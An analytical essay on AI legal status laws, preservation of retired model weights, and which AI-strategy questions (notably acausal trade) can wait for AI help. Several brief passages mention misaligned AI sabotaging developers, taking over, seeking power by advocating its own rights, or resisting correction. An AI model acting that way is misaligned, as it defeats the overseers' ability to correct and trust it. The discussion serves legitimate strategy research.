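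Freitas-Groff's results apply to these laws only loosely, because he studied close votes and 94–2 is not close. A popular bill that fails this year will probably pass in a later one, so passing it now makes less difference. His simulations suggest that when more than 55% of voters support a policy, the effect of passing it is about a quarter smaller after 100 years. But legislators' votes are a poor guide to how strongly the public feels, and few people may notice if these laws remain in force long after the reasons for them no longer apply.

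The Regulatory Review warns that the laws could also discourage research. It compares them to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the US Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. The amendment did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96% and stayed low for more than two decades. Congress also cut the agency's budget in 1996 by the amount it had been spending on such research, which weakens the comparison because the AI laws don't cut anyone's funding. Congress later resumed the funding but left the amendment in place, so a law's practical effects can sometimes be reversed without changing its text.

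A blanket ban may also rule out arrangements that would help people. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could make them easier to hold accountable. A system with its own goals needs money or computing power to pursue them, so a court could deter it by threatening to take these away. The system would not have to be conscious for this to work, just as a corporation does not. Nobody has shown that real AI systems would be deterred this way, and a system that owned property could use it to gain power. Still, a state that forbids every kind of legal status cannot run even a small trial to find out.

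### Keeping retired models

Companies can keep some choices open without any change in the law. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves, and keeping them makes it possible to run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they expressed, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

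Storing an AI model costs little. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which would cost several hundred dollars a year at ordinary cloud prices. Protecting the files from thieves costs more, since a stolen copy of a powerful model could be dangerous. But deletion would be irreversible, and researchers may one day learn to tell whether the model had interests. Storing the model therefore keeps a valuable option open at a small cost.

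If the being that matters is a particular running copy, with its own memories of a conversation or a long task, preserving the model's weights alone will not bring it back. Preservation also doesn't help a model that suffers while it is in use, and somebody might later run the preserved model in worse conditions. If the company goes bankrupt, its promise to keep the weights could lapse unless it has already arranged for another organisation to take over the files.

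### Whether early norms stick

The strategy researchers who would postpone most questions about space would also postpone much of the work on AI welfare. They see little value today in working out exactly how companies should respond to a model's reports about itself, or which ways of deploying a model would improve its welfare. They expect later researchers to do this better, unless digital minds appear in large numbers very soon.

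One critic replies that the best reason to work on AI welfare now is to prevent bad norms from becoming fixed, or to establish good ones that require little sacrifice. The subject will soon attract public attention anyway, perhaps for misleading reasons such as a chatbot's emotional language, and people who have already thought about it could improve the debate.

Those who favour postponement also want some early work on provisional measures, on when digital minds might appear, and on which decisions would be hard to reverse, so they differ from the critic mainly over how likely early norms are to last. Freitas-Groff's study gives the critic only limited support on this point because it is about laws, and he guesses that cultural change and company policies don't last as long as public policy. Anthropic could quickly drop its promise about weights, for example, whereas repealing Tennessee's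 law would take a vote in both houses.

A measure that imposes little burden can be worth taking even if it may not last. In 2025, Anthropic gave some of its models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. If the models have no interests, a few users suffer a small inconvenience. If they do, the measure helps even if the company abandons it after a year. This reasoning does not extend to measures that are burdensome or interfere with safety research. A rule against deceiving AI systems, for instance, could prevent researchers from testing how a model behaves when given false signs that nobody is watching.

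Waiting for AI advice also poses a difficulty peculiar to this subject, because the advice would come from systems whose own status was in question. A system that recommended rights for AI systems might be honest or might be seeking power, and one that recommended against them might only be repeating what its developer had trained it to believe. People could check some of the reasoning, but the question is partly philosophical, and AI's conclusions are hardest to verify in philosophical work. Trustworthy help may therefore arrive later on this question than on vaccine design or space law.

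### Sunset clauses and provisional rules

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If laws last mainly because people stop paying attention to them, a sunset clause addresses the cause by forcing another vote. The Regulatory Review suggests that Oklahoma's bill could have included a ten-year sunset. The bill would still have prevented companies from shifting blame onto their software, but legislators would have had to reconsider the question.

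When a law has a sunset clause, Congress may renew it or let it expire. Congress passed a ban on certain semi-automatic weapons in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and let it expire in 2004. Parts of the PATRIOT Act, an anti-terrorism law, were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending them until they lapsed in 2020. Two examples are too few to establish how often sunset clauses lead to a serious review.

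Ten years is a long time if AI changes as quickly as some people expect. A state could choose two or three years, though it would then have to vote more often. The Regulatory Review also proposes a trigger, under which the legislature would have to review the law if a body such as the US National Academies found that scientific understanding of AI minds had materially changed. But a formal scientific assessment can take more than a year, and experts may disagree about what counts as a material change. It would be safer to require a review on a fixed date or after the trigger, whichever comes first.

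British law on animals is flexible in a different way, because it is easier to widen than to narrow. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters. The Regulatory Review overlooks this list when it praises the United Kingdom for setting up a committee to advise on animal sentience instead of legislating which species qualify. Ministers can add other invertebrates without a new act, but they have no matching power to remove animals. This asymmetry is sensible when the law only requires officials to consider a creature's welfare, but it would be reckless in a law that granted voting rights.

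A sunset clause suits a law that denies AI systems legal status much better than one that gives them power. If Utah's law against AI legal personhood expired, AI systems would still have no rights, and judges would be free to consider whether they should. If a law that gave AI systems the vote were due to expire, the AI voters could elect legislators who would renew it. Political rights should therefore wait until people understand far more about the systems. If a government later wanted to represent digital minds, it could give them a fixed share of seats in the legislature, so that making more copies would not bring more power.

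Property rights are an intermediate case. A state could let a few AI systems hold a capped fund to pay for damage they cause. The trial would end on a date set in advance, and any remaining money would return to whoever supplied it. AI Frontiers recommends small experiments of this sort. Welfare protections carry less risk, because a ban on gratuitous cruelty gives AI systems no money or votes they could use to defend the ban.

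Such provisional rules would give each side much of what it wants. They leave the detailed questions for later and make it less likely that a hasty answer will last by default. But an industry could still grow in the meantime, and by the renewal date it may have the money to get the answer it prefers. Legislators could reduce this problem by announcing now that companies should expect no compensation if the law later restricts how they use AI systems. Courts might still award some, but investors could not claim they had no warning.

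## Acausal trade: neglectedness and work that others will do later

Acausal trade is far more obscure than the possible question of AI's legal status, which legislators in 12 American states have at least noticed. *Acausal trade*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's topic guide, defines it as speculative cooperation between two agents who cannot communicate or affect each other, but who can each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. For example, two civilisations too far apart to exchange signals might each care a little about what happens in the other's part of the universe. If they reason in similar ways, each can take its own willingness to cooperate as a sign that the other is willing too. People today can only guess what such distant civilisations want. Advanced AI might predict it much better, so the subject may become practical only late in an intelligence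 explosion, if it ever does.

The stakes of acausal trade could be enormous. Chi Nguyen's *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024) considers whether agents across the whole universe could gain from cooperating this way. Few people work on the subject, which is usually a reason to work on it. But that may not matter if AI will do far more of the work before anyone needs an answer.

### The standard argument from neglectedness

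People tend to do the most useful work on a problem first, so each further hour achieves less than the one before. A common way to model this is to assume logarithmic returns. If people have put *W* years of work into a problem, the value they have achieved is

*V* = *k* ln *W*,

where *k* reflects how important and how tractable the problem is. The value of a little more work is the derivative,

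d*V*/d*W* = *k*/*W*,

so it is inversely proportional to the work already done. If two problems have the same *k*, and one has received 10 years of work and the other 1,000, the next year of work is worth 100 times as much on the first.

The formula fails for a subject that almost nobody has studied, because the value of the next hour of work becomes infinite as *W* approaches zero. The first few years of work on a confusing subject may also achieve very little, because nobody yet knows which questions make sense. Acausal trade may still be at that stage.

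### Counting the work still to come

If nobody needs the answer until some later date, the total that matters is the work people and AI will have done by then. Let *L* be the work that others will do between now and that date. An extra year of work today is then worth

*k*/(*W* + *L*).

Suppose acausal trade has received 10 years of work and will receive the equivalent of 990 more from AI before anyone has to act on it. A safeguard against coups has received 100 years of work but will receive only 20 more, because a government needs it soon. If *k* is the same for both, the standard version makes work on acausal trade look ten times as valuable as work on the safeguard, while the time-adjusted version makes work on the safeguard about eight times as valuable.

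The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave similar advice in the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that he sees a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one, so its value is that of having the information in the meantime. If AI would solve a problem in year 6 and a person solves it in year 5, the benefit is having the answer for one extra year, however brilliant the solution. If nobody can use the answer until year 8, solving it early has no benefit. Bostrom repeats a colleague's quip that winning a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, proves that someone could have done important work but didn't. He suggests leaving some of philosophy's eternal questions to more competent successors, and working in the meantime to make it more likely that such successors will exist.

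One critic objects that this treats talent as interchangeable, when somebody who is superb at pure mathematics may be mediocre at the more urgent problem or bored by it. A member of the reading group thinks Bostrom has the order backwards. The member argues that the hardest questions in his book are about what is valuable, that philosophy is further behind than any other field, and that science would ideally slow down until philosophy caught up. This shows that philosophy is important and slow, but not that people have to do it before AI can help. They would have to only if somebody had to make a decision that depended on a philosophical answer before AI could supply one they had reason to trust. That could happen, since people find it especially hard to check AI's work in philosophy.

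Waiting also requires a way to know when to stop. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared working to prevent AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars. Another member of the group replied that overcrowding on Mars would be obvious when it came. It may not be obvious when useful work on AI becomes possible, and that point could come too late.

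### The essay on what to postpone

Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar turned the time-adjusted version into a general policy for AI strategy researchers in their 2026 essay, *Which questions can't we punt?* They note that there are more open questions than anyone has time for. Once AI has multiplied the capacity to answer them, research done today could be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps before that point or makes the AI help arrive sooner or work better. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on decisions people will have to make before then.

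They define the early period as ending a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level. This delay gives the new capacity time to produce something. Their rough guess is that the hundredfold growth will take five years, which would require capacity to multiply by about 2.5 every year. Their range runs from 1.5 years, which would require it to multiply by more than 20 a year, to 15 years, which would require only about 1.4 a year.

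The early period does not end at any particular stage of AI progress. If AI can't do strategic research until late, the early period could include a great deal of upheaval, which people would have to get through mostly on their own thinking. If AI can do it early, little else may have changed by the time it can help. Vaintrob and her co-authors assume that AI progress is continuous enough for small transformations to usually come before big ones.

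As with space governance, they presume that any question about the later stages can wait unless there is a specific reason to take it up now. It isn't enough that the subject is important and few people have worked on it. They apply the same presumption to designing laws for coexistence with superintelligent agents, and to working out exactly which misaligned AI systems would accept a deal instead of sabotaging their developers. They are also wary of planning backwards from the distant future, because the reasoning passes through several periods that nobody understands.

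Their exceptions for coups, space and digital minds, such as building coalitions and finding out which early choices would be hard to reverse, also apply to other late questions. They also see a low-effort first attempt at an answer as a useful hedge in case the question can't wait after all. New concepts may be worth developing too, since AI might become good at research within existing concepts before it can invent better ones.

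The last exception matters a lot for acausal trade. Vaintrob and her co-authors say it could be worth firming up the subject's foundations and looking for cases where it might matter early. They tentatively doubt that detailed arguments about it will affect what people do in the early period. But much of the work on acausal trade is foundational, so a researcher in the field could accept the whole essay and change very little. One commenter is sceptical of the exception because foundational work is probably the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate. The presumption would be more effective if researchers using this exception had to name a decision that the new concept would improve.

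### Ord's reply: a discount, not a filter

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that the argument would succeed if people knew which topics would get a hundred times as much work before anyone needed the results. But they don't know this. The intelligence explosion might happen inside one company that never looks at the question. AI might be slow to improve at the kind of thinking the question requires. Or people might need the answer earlier in the explosion than they expected.

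Suppose that with probability *p*, later work will bring the total on a topic to 100 times what it would otherwise be, and that if this does not happen there will be no appreciable later work. An hour of work today is worth a hundredth of its original value if the later work comes, and its full value if not. On average it therefore keeps

(1 − *p*) + *p*/100

of its value.

| Chance of hundredfold later work | Share of its value that an hour of work today keeps |
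|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 90% | 10.9% |
| 99% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 1.0% |

Work done today matters mostly if no help comes, so averaging the amount of work understates the value of an hour today. At even odds, the topic would get about 50 times as much work on average, which suggests that an hour today keeps only 2% of its value. That figure is too low by a factor of 25.

A 50% chance of massive later work is therefore a reason to halve the estimated value of working on a topic, but not to rule it out. Ord points out that people often differ by more than a factor of two in how much they could achieve on different topics. A philosopher who would be three times as productive on acausal trade as on anything more immediate should stay with it if the chance of massive later work is 50%, but switch if the chance is 90%.

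The effect on a whole field is similar. With logarithmic returns, the best total amount of work on each topic is roughly proportional to *k*(1 − *p*). Suppose 100 people divide their time between two equally important topics, and AI is certain not to help with one of them in time. The other, late topic should get about 33 people if its *p* is 50%, and 9 if it is 90%. If the late topic is three times as important, it should get 23 even at 90%. These totals include people already working on the topic, so if there were only two, the field should add more. Ord concludes that late topics deserve more than the minimal hedge Vaintrob and her co-authors had in mind.

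He was unsure how best to relax the assumption that help is either overwhelming or absent. Intermediate amounts of help don't seem to change the conclusion much. If a topic is equally likely to get no extra work, 10 times as much work in total, or 100 times as much, an hour of work today keeps (1 + 0.1 + 0.01)/3, or 37%, of its value. Nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility of no extra work.

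### Working for the futures in which help fails to come

Cotton-Barratt accepted the arithmetic but thought it might be wrong to apply it as a simple discount. If today's work is useful mainly when AI help doesn't arrive in time, researchers should ask what those futures are like and how much they can influence them. He expects those futures to be significantly worse than ones where help does arrive in time, though this doesn't settle in which of them an hour of work achieves more.

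Let *m* be how much an hour of work achieves in those futures, as a multiple of the original estimate. The value of an hour today is then about (1 − *p*)*m* times that estimate. If help fails to come because a misaligned AI has taken over, nobody will act on human research about acausal trade, and *m* is close to zero. If help fails to come because officials have to decide in a hurry with only published human work to guide them, *m* could be well above 1. With *p* at 90%, an *m* of 0.2 leaves 2% of the original estimate and an *m* of 3 leaves 30%. These figures are invented, but they show that the reason help fails to come can matter as much as the probability that it fails to come.

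Conditioning on futures in which no advanced AI advice comes in time should also affect what researchers write. Officials in a hurry would have little use for a long programme of theory. They would need a short account of which commitments to avoid and why. Ord agreed that this conditioning was technically correct. He thought it fairly easy to do within a project, by imagining that no such advice will come in time, but harder when choosing between projects.

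They also agreed that people may be able to make the help more likely. Doing so would benefit every postponed question. If there are 20 such questions, and failing to get AI help would cause a loss of 10 units on each, then raising the chance of help by one percentage point would reduce the expected loss by 20 × 10 × 0.01 = 2 units. One commenter wondered whether strategy researchers should concentrate on a good handover to AI and stop doing strategy for its own sake, but noted that the two may overlap, because it is easier to hire someone for a job you know how to do yourself. A few people who have tried to do careful work on acausal trade would be better able to tell whether an AI had done it well.

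### Can anyone be 90% sure?

Ord thinks it is hard to be more than 90% confident that a great deal of AI analysis will be done before it is needed. He mentions three risks: outsiders may not have access to the tools, people may need the analysis early so that others have time to get used to the ideas, and AI may become very good at engineering well before it is good at philosophy. If each risk had an independent 5% chance of preventing timely help, the chance of timely help would be 0.95³, or about 86%. For that chance to exceed 90%, each risk would have to be below about 3.5%.

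Cotton-Barratt thinks higher confidence is reasonable for some questions. During something like a technological singularity, some tasks will become possible long before others. People may not do a task as soon as it becomes feasible, but they probably will once it is very easy. He suggests that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon.

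Cotton-Barratt and Ord also start from different expectations. Cotton-Barratt expects tools for strategic research to be in use before most of the radical changes, because they are obvious to build and many people will want them. Ord puts less weight on this future. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Ord thinks self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible enough to prepare for. Without an explosion, there would be less AI labour each year but more years before the late questions arose, so this view does not by itself make *p* low.

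The Moon example is convincing for problems that require a lot of construction. Nobody can divide up galaxies before building the probes, and the building gives strategists time to think. Acausal trade might not allow that time, because it requires only agents who can reason about one another. An AI system could start to take it seriously as soon as it could do that reasoning, perhaps before any human institution had asked for advice. Confidence above 90% that the work can wait therefore seems harder to justify here than for interstellar property law, although both are on the same list of things to postpone.

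Ord and Cotton-Barratt differ less in practice than it may seem. If *p* rose from 90% to 97%, an hour of work would retain 4% of its value instead of 11%, which matters a lot to someone choosing a career. But Cotton-Barratt would base only part of the research portfolio on his expectation that help will arrive in time, and Ord agrees that lateness is an important factor.

### Which kinds of work are worth doing early

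These calculations treat an hour of work now and an hour later as interchangeable. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) had already given one general reason to work later and four to work earlier.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. A researcher might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then learn that the real danger was elsewhere or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

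The reasons to start early are that some work changes the effectiveness of everything after it:

- *Course setting* corrects the direction of a whole effort, and a correction saves more when it comes sooner.
- *Self-improvement* gives a person or organisation a lasting ability that takes little upkeep, as when someone gets a degree at the start of a career.
- *Growth* brings in money or people, who may then bring in more.
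- *Serial depth* is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders cannot start on the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they have built the ninth.

Ord thought that work on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early, so he recommended more of this general work over the following decade, which has now passed, and more research on specific risks afterwards. People surveyed at the time gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by around 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years for early efforts to compound. An hour spent recruiting people to a cause that grew by 20% a year would become about 95 hours after 25 years, but only 2.5 hours after five. If AI is going to multiply research capacity a hundredfold in about five years, recruiting human researchers is a much weaker reason to start early than it was in 2014. This does not apply to recruiting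 allies, because AI labour cannot supply their consent.

Serial depth is the factor Ord was least sure about. Researchers studying acausal trade might have to settle how agents should make decisions before they could work out which distant agents are worth cooperating with, and then how to bargain with them. Adding researchers would not allow all these stages to be done at once, but faster researchers could finish them sooner. If six stages would take human researchers a year each, AI that worked 50 times as fast would need about six weeks. That might be too long in a crisis, and people would still need time to understand the result and decide whether to accept it.

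Ord also made exceptions for early specialist research that reveals whether a risk is credible or wins academic respect for a subject. A small effort to find out whether acausal trade is a coherent idea could therefore be valuable, even if most of the theory can wait. If the idea turned out to be a mistake, neither people nor AIs would need to spend more time on it.

### Why early AI systems may matter

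Nguyen (2024) argues in *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* that some work on acausal trade is time-sensitive because it could influence how AI systems reason about the subject. The most important influence may be on an AI system's decision theory, meaning how it makes choices based on its beliefs and goals.

Fox explains in *Gems from the wiki acausal trade* that the idea of acausal trade grew out of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes. Neither player's choice can affect the other's, and defecting yields more whatever the other player does, so a causal reasoner defects.

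Evidential decision theory also treats a player's choice as evidence about what the other player will do. If the players reason alike, one player's cooperation is evidence that the other will probably cooperate too. Let *c* be the probability that they make the same choice. Cooperating is worth 3*c*, and defecting is worth *c* + 5(1 − *c*) = 5 − 4*c*. Cooperating is better if *c* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two AI systems with identical goals could therefore act in opposite ways because they use different decision theories. Nguyen notes in an earlier explainer that the connection between agents' choices weakens as the agents become less alike, so *c* might be well below the threshold for a distant civilisation.

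The LessWrong wiki's *Acausal trade* describes a game in which a player wins a billion dollars by being the only one to ask for it. If several ask, nobody gets anything. If there are 20 players who all reason identically, each should ask with a probability of one in 20, and somebody then wins about 38% of the time. But a causal reasoner who expected the other 19 to do this would ask, because asking gives a 38% chance of winning and staying silent gives none. If all 20 reasoned that way, all would ask and nobody would win.

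Nguyen thinks the decision theory humanity adopts with AI's help may depend on which systems it consults first. Developers and the people they hire to rate AI answers might unintentionally build assumptions into those systems. And if people lose control of AI, they can influence how it treats other agents only through work they did beforehand. Both concerns apply even if AI help arrives on time, since it might arrive with a poor way of reasoning about the subject.

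Learning more could also prevent acausal cooperation, just as a perfect flood forecast stopped the two farmers from agreeing to split their harvests. A farmer who secretly looked at the forecast could hope that the other wouldn't find out, but in acausal cooperation each party has to predict how the other reasons, and Nguyen thinks it would be very hard for one to look without the other knowing. A powerful AI told to learn as much as possible might therefore destroy opportunities to cooperate before anyone realised they existed, so postponing the whole question until AI can investigate it could cause this loss.

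This is a long chain of conjectures. There may be no distant agents similar enough to matter, and evidential reasoning may be a mistake. Nguyen admits that the field is extremely confusing and that nobody knows the correct decision theory, if there is one. She would therefore rather improve AI's competence at such reasoning than push it towards particular views. Models in 2024 were quite bad at decision theory. Researchers could build a benchmark for it, test whether extra training examples help, and check whether a model's stated views match its choices. Such experiments are fairly cheap and would be useful even if acausal trade is impossible, because AI systems will often have to deal with copies of themselves.

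### Problems that nobody asks AI to solve

A hundredfold increase in research capacity helps with a question only if somebody directs that capacity towards it. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while it looks unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so these decision-makers may well allow the release despite them. Researchers and funders are likely to miss the same problems, which leaves them neglected.

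Most officials would presumably find acausal trade hard to understand, and a minister with an excellent AI adviser will ask about jobs and missiles long before distant civilisations. A problem's obscurity is therefore some evidence that it will remain neglected even when research takes little effort. Suppose there is a 90% chance that capable AI exists in time, but only a 70% chance that anyone then uses it to study acausal trade. The chance of massive later work is then 63% rather than 90%, so an hour of work today keeps about 38% of its value instead of 11%.

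Dai argues that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it, and is usually the better goal. A solution is of little use if the people who build and release AI do not see why they need it. Dai also argues that solving legible problems can do harm. Suppose a company will not release a system until it has fixed two obvious faults, which will take four years. Meanwhile, a small group needs three years to solve a problem the company has never noticed. If extra researchers help fix the obvious faults in two years, the company will release the system a year before the group finishes.

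Some commenters distrust the argument that good work should be held back because others will respond badly to it. Dai accepts that solving a legible problem may be a prerequisite for solving an illegible one, as when researchers learn from aligning current models how to align more capable ones. Another objection is that competition might lead a company to release a system even if everyone could see a 20% chance of catastrophe. If so, fixing a legible problem would make the release safer without bringing it forward. But making illegible problems legible would then achieve less too. Dai's argument is strongest where leaders are cautious about the dangers they understand, and the record of AI companies on this is mixed.

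A commenter compares Dai's reasoning with a question that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked in a 2023 talk. Shlegeris imagined a company about to deploy transformative AI and doing its sensible best to keep it safe, and asked what technical research he could do now to improve its plan. His question is a practical way to estimate time-adjusted neglectedness because it starts from what competent people will already have done by the deadline. It suggests that, for acausal trade, a short warning about hasty commitments and dangerous information would be more useful than a theory that the company's own AI could work out.

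Dai doubts that even a maximum effort could make all the problems he worries about legible to the right people. In a follow-up, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, he hopes that future AI advisers might recognise them instead. The advisers would need to be good at philosophy, and he considers making them so another neglected and mostly illegible problem. Philosophically competent advisers could raise questions that no official had thought to ask. Work on this competence would help with many postponed philosophical questions, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

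### What the other tests add

Trustworthy help with acausal trade may arrive late, because much of the work is philosophical and nobody can test the conclusions against a reply from a distant civilisation. A few mistakes would be irreversible. People cannot unlearn information that has ruined a chance to cooperate, and a system that binds itself to a policy towards other agents may be designed so that nobody can release it from that policy. Later researchers can correct most errors of theory.

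If one AI system becomes dominant, its way of reasoning might become entrenched without anyone having chosen it. Until then, a developer that finds its model reasons badly about decision theory should be able to correct this fairly easily by training the next one differently. This will become harder if other systems learn from the model's output or if the model gains enough power to resist correction. Developers could keep the question open with little effort by training their systems not to make binding commitments on acausal grounds and to refer such proposals to people.
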